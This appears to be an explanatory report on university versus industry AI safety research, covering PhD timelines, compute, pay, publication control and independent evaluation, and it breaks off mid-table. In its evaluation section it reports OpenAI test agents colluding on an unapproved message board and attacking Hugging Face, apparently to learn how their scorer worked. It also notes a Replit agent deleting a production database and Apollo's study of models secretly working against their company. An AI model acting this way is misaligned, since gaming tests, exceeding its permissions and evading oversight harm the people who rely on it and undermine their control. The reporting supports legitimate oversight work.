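By then OpenAI's target date for having an automated AI researcher would have passed. *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 post by OpenAI, gives that date as March 2028, about 18 months into her degree. By contrast, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey from April and May 2026 in which the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, a system better than a leading professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.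 On that forecast she would have 18 or 19 years of work between graduating and the arrival of AGI.

These dates are useful extremes, but they refer to different milestones. OpenAI's is a company's goal for an automated researcher, which could arrive long before AGI in the survey's sense. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

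Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone who starts safety work immediately produces one unit of useful research a year. A doctoral student produces half a unit a year for five years, because of courses, teaching and learning from mistakes, and then 1.5 units a year because she is better trained. Suppose also that human research stops being useful on the chosen date. This is a harsh assumption, since people may still need to check what automated researchers do.

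| Human research stops being useful | Without a PhD | With a PhD |
|---|---|---|
| March 2028 | 1.5 units | 0.75 units |
| September 2036 | 10 units | 10 units |
| September 2050 | 24 units | 31 units |

A five-year doctorate breaks even after ten years, in 2036, and a six-year one in 2038. If the training makes her only 20 per cent more productive, the five-year doctorate does not break even until 2044. If she does as much useful research while studying as she would have done otherwise, the doctorate breaks even as soon as she graduates. Her choice of research during the doctorate therefore matters as much as the arrival date.

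She does not know which date is right. If she considers only the first and last rows, the doctorate has the higher expected output unless she thinks the early date is more than about 90 per cent likely, because it produces 0.75 units less if the early date is right and seven more if the late date is. People who expect powerful AI soon often add that research matters far more just before it arrives. If she counts each unit in the early case as ten, the threshold falls to about 48 per cent. Much of the disagreement about PhDs is over how likely the early date is and how much more research would matter then. She can leave partway through, so starting a doctorate in 2026 does not commit her to finishing it in 2032.

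### The case for more PhDs, and the replies

Supporters argue that universities are the only institutions that already train researchers in large numbers. A doctorate gives students years of practice at choosing research questions, with an experienced adviser to tell them when a choice is bad. Students are also freer than company employees to study things a company would not want published. Three Buterin fellows at MIT, ETH Zurich and Cambridge collaborated on *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a critical survey of the method that chatbot developers depend on.

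One objection to a doctorate is that it is too slow. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that people who expect AGI to take off within two years may feel they have no time to stand around writing. A result in biology may take a six-year doctorate, while many AI experiments take weeks. This is a good objection to long, badly chosen projects, but it is less persuasive when the student publishes useful work from the second year.

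Pay is a harder problem for PhD funders. Companies and non-profits now run short fellowships that pay at several times the rate of a doctoral stipend. Anthropic's lasts four months and pays $3,850 a week in the United States, plus about $15,000 a month for computing, according to Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026*. A fellow earns about $66,000 in total, more than a Buterin fellow gets in a year and a half. One month of the computing budget is over twice what a Cooperative AI fellow gets for computing and conferences in a year. The MATS training programme will pay $6,400 a month for 12 weeks from January 2027, with up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects, according to its announcement.

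These programmes also train many people. Anthropic says that more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025 and that over 65 per cent have published work from their fellowships. That is more than three times the 60 students York plans to train, but York's students would receive 240 years of training in total, at four years each, compared with about 67 years for 200 fellows at four months each. Short fellowships suit people who can already do research, and many of them learned how at a university.

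Company fellowships do not necessarily give researchers the access that draws people to companies. Anthropic's fellows mainly use open models and public interfaces. OpenAI's safety fellowship, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027, requires no academic credentials and provides mentors and computing support, but fellows cannot use the company's internal systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026). Fellows' advantages over doctoral students are money, computing and mentors who know what the companies consider urgent. Anthropic says its fellows investigate some of its highest-priority questions, so they give up some of the freedom that a good adviser would allow.

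Many students now combine the two routes. Aashiq Muhamed, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon who studies whether AI agents secretly collude, has been through MATS twice. Two others in the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 group of fellows were working at MATS when the foundation chose them. The fellowship is meant for current and future doctoral students.

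## How company research differs in pay, computing power and secrecy

### The same project inside a company

Suppose the student who wanted to know whether safety training survives retraining had skipped his doctorate and joined the safety team at a frontier AI company. Menking and colleagues observed that companies mostly reward research that serves the business, so his manager would want to know how the answer would help the company. A team working on long-term AI risks may have more freedom.

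A company that lets customers retrain its models could easily justify the project, because a customer could use the service to strip out the safeguards. Other subjects are harder to justify. Delaney and colleagues considered three reasons a company might pay for safety research: to improve its reputation, to comply with regulation, or to make its products more useful. They identified three subjects on which the companies had published little and had no growing reason to publish more. These were deliberately building a misbehaving model to study it, the safety of several AI systems interacting, and systems designed to be safe from the start, for example with formal proofs of how they will behave.

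That analysis dates from 2024. Companies have more reason to study misbehaving agents now that Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed rogue behaviour by their own agents, as CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* noted in October 2026. But a professor choosing a subject can still ask whether a company would profit from the answer, and leave the subject to companies if so.

| | University lab | Frontier AI company |
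|---|---|---|
| Who picks the question | Professor and student, within what funders and reviewers accept | Researcher and manager, within what the business supports |
| Who does the work | Mostly doctoral students, over several years | Salaried researchers and engineers |
| Models studied | Open-weight models, or closed ones through a public interface | The company's own models, though access varies |
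| Approval before release | Usually none | At OpenAI, policy, communications and legal staff |
| Reward | Papers, citations, grants, tenure | Pay, stock, promotion |

A company can quickly assign several engineers to a project, and it can drop the project just as quickly when priorities change. Doctoral students usually keep their subject even after the field has lost interest in it. David Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they must work in industry to study state-of-the-art models, but some company employees report having little more access than academics.

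### Four GPUs and a hundred thousand

Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models, and hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing, according to Transformer. Universities no longer compete at this scale. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that companies produced nearly 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024, and that the research organisation Epoch AI identified none from academia. It adds that the computing used to train notable models has been doubling roughly every five months, which means it grows more than fivefold each year. If that rate continued, the largest training runs would be about 150 times bigger at the end of a three-year grant than when a lab bought its machines at the start.

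The best-known survey of academics' computing resources, *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), covered 50 researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85 per cent had no budget for renting computing from cloud companies. A machine with eight A100s, a common Nvidia data-centre chip, cost less than $200,000 to buy but about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years.

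In a survey of 50 academics by Khandelwal and colleagues, two-thirds rated their university's computing at three out of five or lower. Some complained of waiting two or three days for a GPU, and longer near conference deadlines. A professor at an American liberal arts college had no cluster, only a desktop with four consumer GPUs. A respondent in Switzerland was looking forward to a shared system with 10,000 of the newest chips. The survey recruited people by word of mouth and social media, so its respondents may not represent academics in general.

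A larger study, *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), points to the same number, however. It collected papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. Accepted papers that stated how many GPUs they used had a median of four, and the 229 first authors surveyed reported a median project length of about four months. Only about one paper in six stated its number of GPUs. Where a paper could be compared with its author's own account, 46 per cent of authors had used more GPUs than the paper stated, often for experiments they had left out.

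A frontier training run therefore uses at least 25,000 times as many GPUs as a typical academic project, before allowing for the company's newer chips. Computing power seems to matter much less for a paper's influence. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) analysed 13,921 papers from three language-processing conferences and found that those reporting more GPU power tended to get more citations, but that GPU power explained little of the difference in citations between papers. Both studies look mainly at published papers, so they miss experiments that students never tried because they lacked the chips.

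### Which safety questions need frontier scale

Much safety research needs only a few GPUs. Hao and colleagues found that only work on pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, used significantly more GPUs than other work. Retraining a finished model, attacking it or examining its internal workings takes far less computing power. Delaney and colleagues suggest that universities may be especially well suited to interpretability because improving its methods does not require the largest models. Universities can also investigate the student's question about safety training, do theoretical work and study how people supervise AI, although studies of supervision are expensive for other reasons.

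Questions about pre-training are harder to study. Suppose a student wants to know whether removing dangerous material from the training text makes a model safer. She would train three models with the material and three without it, to reduce the effect of chance. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that, with eight A100s and efficient settings, a model with 1 billion parameters takes nine days to train and one with 6.9 billion takes 77. Her six runs would take 54 days with the smaller model and 462 with the larger one. She could finish only the smaller experiment in time for a conference deadline, and even that would need more GPUs than most academics can use for that long.

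Small experiments are still worth doing. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, a model that links images with text. Researchers initially credited much of its success to its training objective, and it took about three years for more controlled experiments to show that the objective mattered less than they had thought. Companies racing to release the next model have little reason to check such explanations.

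Researchers need frontier-scale models to find out what new abilities or dangers appear in much larger models, and whether safeguards that work on small models still work on them. Often a university can study a model that a company has already trained. This takes far less computing power than training one, but it requires the company's permission.

### Shared facilities and Nvidia's pledge

In the United States, the main attempt to narrow the gap is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers computing, data and models from government and private partners. It began as a pilot in January 2024 with partners including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but Government Executive (2026) reports that NAIRR is becoming permanent. The National Science Foundation counts more than 800 research projects supported by the pilot.

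In September 2026 NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years, an average of $7 million a year, to run a NAIRR operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center as a partner (Bruch, 2026). The operations centre will coordinate the organisations that supply computing, run the portal and train users, so the amount of computing available will still depend largely on what those organisations provide.

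Shared facilities don't always reach the researchers with the fewest resources. Allen and Taufer report that from 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71 per cent of users of national computing resources and took roughly three-quarters of the computing time. That period ended before NAIRR began, but they ask whether its permanent version will do better. NAIRR supports AI research generally, so safety projects must compete with other projects.

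Britain has more computing specifically for safety. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol has about 5,500 Nvidia chips for researchers of all kinds, and the government promised about £1 billion for AI research computing by 2030, according to *UK boosts AI ambitions with $1.3B investment* (Tomás, 2025). In October 2026 Nvidia pledged computing worth $50 million a year for five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Most of it will go to the wider safety and security research community, and the rest to Imperial College London and two research labs, one led by Oxford and the other by University College London.

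At an illustrative price of $3 per GPU-hour, the $50 million annual donation would keep about 1,900 GPUs running all year. That is under 2 per cent of the number a frontier training run used in 2025, but enough to give about 475 researchers four GPUs each without a queue. The annual donation, worth about £37 million, is also more than the whole £27 million Alignment Project.

The pledge covers research on agents, so a student working on the theory of learning might not qualify, and students would still need funding for their stipends. Nvidia set the $250 million valuation itself and will deliver the computing through its British cloud partners, so the donation probably costs the company less than that and brings some business to its customers. But a chip maker has less to lose from an embarrassing safety result than a company whose model is being tested.

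### Open-weight models as research material

A lab with enough GPUs still needs a model to study. Hao and colleagues found that researchers used Meta's open-weight Llama models more than any others, ahead of OpenAI's closed GPT models. Downloaded weights let a student inspect a model's internals and keep using it, whereas a company can withdraw a closed model halfway through a doctorate.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about four months. That is less than the time between ICML's submission deadline and the conference. By this measure, publication delays can matter more than the choice of an open model.

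The estimate describes what models can do and is a poor guide to how they misbehave. A closed chatbot usually has filters and monitoring controlled by its developer, and two equally capable models may have had different safety training. The student should therefore be cautious about applying his results to closed models.

In 2026 researchers also began to worry about losing access to some open models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that both companies have been warning American policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a developer who releases a model's weights can no longer revoke access, improve the safeguards or prevent misuse. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, counters that scrutiny of these models could lead to rules that protect the largest companies from competition.

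Much of the argument concerns China. American officials accuse Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another company's model. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, has said his agency views this as a form of intellectual property theft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, although the United States does not yet have detailed safety standards for its own models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". OpenAI, which has released an open model, says advances in Chinese models are not an argument against openness.

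A ban on new downloads would not immediately stop current projects, because labs could keep using their copies unless the rules also covered use. But models are improving so fast that those copies would soon be outdated. American students would have to rely on whatever open models American companies chose to release, and might be unable to repeat experiments that colleagues in Europe or China had done on newer ones. The student's own project shows that Amodei's concern is real, but the same openness lets the student find the weakness and tell people about it.

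### Pay and departures

The largest study of pay, *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades by linking publication records to US Census data on jobs and earnings. The top 1 per cent of publishing scientists in industry now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, a gap that has grown fivefold since 2001.

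The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study, *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, reports that, in 2015 dollars, top pay in industry rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million, while top academic pay rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The share of AI researchers working in industry rose from 48 per cent in 2001 to 68 per cent in 2019. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* mentions a reported offer from Meta of $250 million over four years to a single researcher.

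These amounts are a poor guide to what an ordinary assistant professor could earn in industry. On average, leaving academia permanently for industry raised researchers' earnings 63 per cent above those of similar academics who moved to another academic job. That is still a large difference, especially for someone several years away from a tenure decision. Young researchers moving to large established companies account for most of the recent rise in departures.

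Researchers who moved also wrote 65 per cent fewer papers a year and filed 530 per cent more patents. The rise in patents is less dramatic than it sounds, because their chance of patenting anything in a given year rose by only 6 percentage points. The fall in papers matters more to other researchers, because they can't build on work they never see.

*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki and colleagues, 2025) found that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to leave for industry. After the move, their work tended to become less novel and less influential. The study covered 143,000 researchers and 1.7 million papers from 2000 to 2021, according to a literature review, *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026).

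Yet *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, a 2021 study of the same movement, found that researchers in industry received about twice as many citations on average as academics. Both findings can be true because companies hire people who are already highly cited, so their staff look influential as a group even if each person's work has less influence after the move. Part of the decline may also reflect timing, because people tend to get job offers just after their most successful papers and few could keep up that standard anywhere. Neither study separates safety researchers from the rest, and both end before the hiring boom that followed ChatGPT.

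Researchers move in both directions between universities and AI companies. In 2013 Geoffrey Hinton sold a start-up from his University of Toronto lab to Google and joined the company with two of his graduate students. He left Google in 2023 and has since spoken publicly about the dangers of AI. His Toronto colleague David Duvenaud worked on safety evaluations at Anthropic and then returned to the university. Sam Bowman of New York University went to Anthropic on leave and stayed to lead safety research.

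Safety researchers who leave companies often go to non-profits or government instead of universities. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center used to work at OpenAI. So did the center's founder, Paul Christiano, who is now head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier companies. Someone who has spent five years on unpublished company research has little to put in an application for a professorship, but a non-profit will hire her without a long publication record.

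Some professors work for both a university and a company. Akcigit and colleagues found that, from about 2017, a growing share of AI academics' income came from second jobs. A professor who advises a company two days a week keeps her students and learns which problems the company considers urgent, but she may not be free to criticise it or to publish what she learns there.

Universities cannot match the top salaries, so efforts to keep academics tend to rely on other incentives. Andy Konwinski, a billionaire co-founder of the software company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity, is encouraging academics to stay at universities and publish open research. The Information reported in June 2026 that he was responding to frontier companies' decision to publish less of their research. His effort could attract people who care about open publication, but it would not help someone who wants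 to study a model that only its developer can run.

### Who decides what gets published

A professor can usually post a finished paper the same day. At OpenAI, a paper had to pass an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who looked for unflattering implications, according to a former employee who spoke anonymously to Transformer. Most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look, not whether it was correct. The former employee said this affected which projects people started, since they did not want to spend months on work the company might refuse to release.

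A former OpenAI researcher, possibly the same person, told Transformer that the company demanded much less evidence for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. Hilton, who worked there from 2018 to 2023, felt relatively well insulated from commercial pressure, though he thought that insulation was probably harder to maintain now. Transformer dates the change to about 2022, when OpenAI and DeepMind began to commercialise their products.

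This evidence is thin because it comes from one or two anonymous people and Hilton, all at a single company, and the article includes no reply from OpenAI. But companies have defensible reasons for holding some safety work back, such as the risk of helping attackers. Delaney and colleagues point out that this risk is much greater for some research on resisting attacks than for interpretability research, which is relatively harmless to publish. An outsider who sees a company publish plenty of interpretability research and little on its safeguards therefore can't tell whether it is being careful or hiding a weakness.

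Even mild filtering can make a company's published research more reassuring than its full findings. In a hypothetical example, a company's researchers finish 100 studies, half reassuring and half worrying. Reviewers release 90 per cent of the reassuring studies and 60 per cent of the worrying ones. The company therefore publishes 45 reassuring studies and 30 worrying ones, so 60 per cent of the public record is reassuring. If researchers respond by starting only 30 of the 50 worrying studies, the company publishes 18 of them, and the record becomes 71 per cent reassuring although the models have not changed.

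Conferences prefer surprising results, which biases university research toward worrying findings. Readers therefore have reason to be cautious about worrying findings from academics and reassuring ones from companies.

Companies also rely less on the conferences that academic careers depend on. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) concluded that top conferences have become less important to the visibility of large technology companies' research. A company can publish a report on its own website and expect other researchers to read it, even if no independent reviewer has checked it.

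Students who do research inside a company face these rules too. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of an NSF workshop, notes that internships and joint projects can give academics access to company clusters with up to tens of thousands of GPUs, but that the academics cannot always publish or share the results. A student who needs three papers for her thesis should agree on publication terms with the company before she starts.

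### Agent security in products and in papers

Companies and researchers who publish papers also favour different solutions to the same problem. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026), from the University of California, Los Angeles, compares 21 AI agent products, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, with the research literature as of April 2026. It sorts safeguards into five types. All 21 products rely on people to set limits or approve actions.

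| Safeguard | How it works | Papers | Products (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope configuration | The user sets which folders or services the agent may reach | 4 | 16 |
| Runtime approval | The user allows or refuses individual actions | 5 | 15 |
| Policy specification | The user writes rules for the agent | 13 | 14 |
| Trust labelling | The user marks which sources of data the agent can trust | 8 | 0 |
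| Intent anchoring | The system checks each action against the user's original request | 5 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that researchers neglect the safeguards companies use and concentrate on ones that nobody deploys. Of the 35 papers in the table, 22 are about the three types of safeguard that companies use, and policy specification has more papers than any other type. But the research on policy specification differs from what companies deploy. Researchers design formal languages for rules that a computer can enforce exactly but most people can't write. Products often accept rules in ordinary English and rely on the model to follow them, which may fail if an attacker has already manipulated the model.

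The zeros are more striking, but they come from public documents, and a company could run an automatic check without announcing it. Wang and colleagues believe companies have learned from experience that people judge what they want more reliably than a second model does, and an attacker might also fool that model. Companies may also favor approval buttons because they are easy to build and make the user partly responsible for what happens next.

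Neither companies nor universities have solved the problem of controlling what AI agents are allowed to do. A single coding task can produce dozens of requests for approval, and people soon approve them without reading. If they choose "always allow" instead, the agent's permissions keep growing. In July 2025, an agent from the company Replit deleted a production database, which Wang and colleagues attribute to overly broad permissions. Testing how users behave once they tire of the requests would help, but the cost of studying people probably discourages academics from doing so too.

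Some of the papers on trust labelling that Wang and colleagues cite have authors at Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so this is not purely a split between universities and companies. Company researchers who publish also seem to like automatic solutions. One published method asks for approval only when an action looks risky. In controlled experiments it stopped every targeted attack and made the agent only 2 per cent less useful, but none of the 21 products had adopted the method.

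## University researchers as independent evaluators of frontier AI

Companies screen much of what they publish about their own models, so the public also needs evidence from third-party evaluators, people or organisations outside the developer who test its models or check its safety practices. University researchers seem well suited to this because they don't work for the company and their employer expects them to publish. Yet non-profits and government institutes, with access that few professors have, did most of the best-known outside testing in 2026.

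### What tenure protects

An evaluator's independence depends on who pays her, who grants access to the model, who decides what she may publish, and who can punish her for an unwelcome result.

Tenured professors have the strongest protection against losing their salaries or jobs. Their universities pay them whatever a company thinks of their work, and can't easily dismiss them for embarrassing a possible donor. But they rely on grants to fund their students and computing, and some of those grants come from companies. A company can also retaliate without affecting a professor's job, by closing their account, threatening to sue or declining to work with them again. Students and postdocs have no tenure, and many hope to work for the companies they might test.

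A university researcher is free to test a public chatbot and publish the results the same day. To see more, she usually has to sign a confidentiality agreement, and its terms then matter more than her tenure in determining what she can publish. Many American universities refuse research contracts that let a sponsor veto publication, though they often accept a short delay while the sponsor checks for confidential information. These policies help a professor reject a bad contract, but the company can then invite someone less demanding.

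Tenure doesn't entitle a university researcher to access a company's models, and it doesn't stop the company from watching how she uses the access she gets. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that people can't fully trust an evaluation unless the evaluator and the company each have privacy from the other. A company that can read her test questions in its logs could train its next model on them, or learn what she is looking for.

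### Scorecards and a leaderboard

Academics have therefore done much of their best-known evaluation work without asking permission. For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT score companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses the sources of its training data. In the first edition, in October 2023, ten companies averaged 37. For the second, in May 2024, the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and the average rose to 58. The companies disclosed information that had not been public on about 17 indicators each. In 2025 the average fell to 40, but the team had also revised the indicators, so the two scores are hard to compare. The indicators measure only disclosure, so a company can score well by openly describing poor safety practices.

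The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades AI companies on their safety practices. The institute's staff collect public documents and companies' survey answers, and a panel of outside experts, mostly academics, assigns the grades. Stuart Russell and David Krueger have both served on the panel. In the July 2025 edition, the best overall grade was Anthropic's C+. The panellists are largely independent of the companies but less so of the institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI and helped fund Russell's research in 2015. Readers can allow for this known bias, and for the possibility that a panel less worried about catastrophe might have graded the same evidence more generously.

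An evaluator that starts at a university may not stay independent. LMArena, a leaderboard for chatbots, began in 2023 as a project by Berkeley researchers. Users choose the better of two answers from unnamed models, and the site ranks models by these votes. In 2025 the researchers turned it into a company, which raised $100 million in a round co-led by the University of California's investment office. It has since sold evaluation services to companies whose models it ranks.

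A 2025 study, *The Leaderboard Illusion* by Singh, Nan and colleagues, found that some companies could test many private versions of a model on LMArena and publish only the best score. As MINT Lab notes in its newsletter on AI governance, Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. Publishing only the best of 27 scores rewards luck. The study also found that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all LMArena's data on users' questions and votes, which could help them train models to please its voters. LMArena disputed parts of the study and said its policy of allowing private tests was public.

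The study had its own conflict of interest because its lead researchers worked at Cohere, a company with models on the leaderboard. They collaborated with academics at universities including Princeton and Stanford. But outsiders could check much of the argument against public data instead of having to trust the researchers.

### The safe-harbor campaign

Testing a product without permission can break its terms of use. To test whether a chatbot would help a fraudster, a researcher has to ask for what a fraudster would ask for, and the company's software may close her account. In March 2024 more than 200 researchers signed an open letter asking companies to protect such work. According to ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*, they complained that companies applied rules against misuse so broadly that evaluators feared bans and lawsuits. Knight First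 Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* announced the letter and an accompanying paper.

A safe harbor is a promise not to ban or sue researchers who test a system in good faith and under stated rules. The proposal for AI had a legal part and a technical part. AI as Normal Technology's *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* explains that the legal part would protect only researchers who follow a company's vulnerability disclosure policy and can, if necessary, justify their conduct in court. Research that was already illegal would stay illegal. The technical part would stop companies from suspending or slowing down researchers' accounts, which could block their work even if they were protected from lawsuits. Under the proposal, universities and other trusted bodies could decide which researchers get this protection, so that companies would not select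 their own evaluators.

The campaign had some effect before the letter came out. Mearian reported in Computerworld that OpenAI had widened its safe harbor to cover "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the proposal. But the signatories said other companies had suspended researchers' accounts or changed their terms to discourage some evaluations. A year later, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), still described independent evaluation as lacking legal protection. Many researchers did not report the flaws they found, or told only one developer when several had the same problem. CRFM worked with evaluators and companies on a shared reporting process, starting with a checklist for the person who finds the flaw.

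A safe harbor also leaves researchers with the same black-box access as any customer. In 2024, even evaluators invited by the companies got little more. Google paid outside groups to test a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro through its programming interface, and some worked on it only one to three days a week. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a forum page from May 2024, includes a second-hand remark from someone at one of the companies, who thought that outside evaluators were very slow and that the company was far better at finding out what its own models could do.

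### Six days at OpenAI

Companies had a stronger reason to give outsiders access after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and were supposed to be isolated from one another. OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, along with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, to investigate. None of the three came from a university, but the terms of their investigation show what a professor could expect in the same role.

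Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe those terms in unusual detail. OpenAI first planned for them to spend two days on its premises. It invited them back twice, for six days in all, after they questioned how it had compiled the data and pointed out gaps. They worked through about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unapproved message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

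The investigators had to answer seven questions agreed with OpenAI. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how OpenAI investigated it and what the company planned to do about it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, point out that the investigators also could not query the main model involved. The investigators could say what happened but had much less evidence about why it happened.

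OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms. The investigators' private version contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. According to a statement at the front, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the investigators' conclusions, except where noted. This is a useful safeguard because readers can learn how much the redactions matter without seeing what was removed.

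Money and staff were limits too. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models, half the maximum that the National Science Foundation's safety programme offered a small project over three years. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they considered often unreliable. A university group would have needed the credits to analyse so much material in the time, which would have made it dependent on the company it was investigating.

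Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that METR needs good relations with companies and that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders after an accident. They wrote that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictions and wanted a neutral body with access like that of American air-crash investigators, imposed by law if companies would not agree.

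METR has since said that, to investigate an AI agent's misbehaviour thoroughly, investigators should be able to run every model involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Ideally, they could also have a model retrained without some of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

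### The dispute over publication

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would bring in embedded evaluators, who work on the developer's premises with access that outsiders lack. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Amodei said these evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence".

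On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published conditions for making embedded evaluation credible. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks companies to rely on evaluators whom they do not own or govern, who have no other significant business with them, and whose payment does not depend on their findings. Evaluators should have full editorial control and disclose their methods, access and evaluation terms. Companies should also bring in several organisations and let them say where they disagree with one another or with company staff. By October the letter had more than 200 signatures, including Geoffrey Hinton's.

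The two companies were privately asking for something different, according to an October report by Reuters citing unnamed people familiar with the talks. As late as 5 October, both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. They feared evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One idea was to have company employees watch the evaluators at work, and another was to stop anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Reuters also saw an existing contract that can bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

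Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it would keep the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators until they had built a working relationship. OpenAI said it did not want the right to approve a report's full text. Its standard practice was to remove confidential information and let evaluators say whether it had made major redactions.

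These replies answer the charge only in part. Under Anthropic's rule, an evaluator has to earn the right to publish freely, which gives newcomers, as most university groups would be, a reason to be agreeable at first. The effect of OpenAI's rule depends on how broadly the company defines "confidential". Someone who knew about the companies' past dealings told Reuters that the information the companies want to protect often overlaps with what a reader needs to judge a model's risk.

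OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four specialise in evaluating or analysing models, and none is a university. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the terms. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, studying whether its models could secretly work against the company and whether the company's safeguards would detect it. OpenAI may remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

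Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR will study one large training run, a narrower task than it had proposed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluation team and chooses which staff the team can meet. thezvi argues that the agreements fall well short of the employee-like access Altman had promised, but welcomes them as a first step.

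Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with the Hugging Face investigation. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had inappropriately shared information during an outside collaboration on safety. All three publicly criticised the new terms. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make other employees more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

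Terms like these suit a dedicated evaluation organisation better than a university. A doctoral student can't build a thesis on results that a company may remove, and a professor rarely has four free months during the academic year. A ban on working with two companies at once would also stop her from comparing them, which is one of the main reasons to want an academic's opinion.

### How much access an audit needs

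If companies won't give university researchers deep access, it matters how much those researchers can find out without it. In November 2026, Salil Goyal and Sarah Cen of Carnegie Mellon and Daniel Ho of Stanford tested how far an auditor with little access could compensate with more data or computing power.

In their experiments, the auditor trains a probe, a small neural network that estimates one property of a model from whatever the auditor can see of it. They varied the auditor's access, data and compute. At the lowest level of access, the auditor saw only the model's output. Higher levels added numerical scores or word probabilities, and then the model's hidden layers, which hold its intermediate calculations, starting with the one nearest the output. Data was the number of queries or transcripts, and compute was the number of adjustable parameters in the probe. They ran each combination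 64 times with different random choices and measured how well the probe did on cases it had not seen.

The researchers then drew a level curve through the combinations of access, data and compute that performed equally well. If the curve connects a point with much data and little access to one with little data and much access, an auditor can make up for less of one with more of the other. If it runs parallel to the compute axis, a larger probe doesn't help.

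They applied this method to three tasks.

| Task | Models audited | What helped most |
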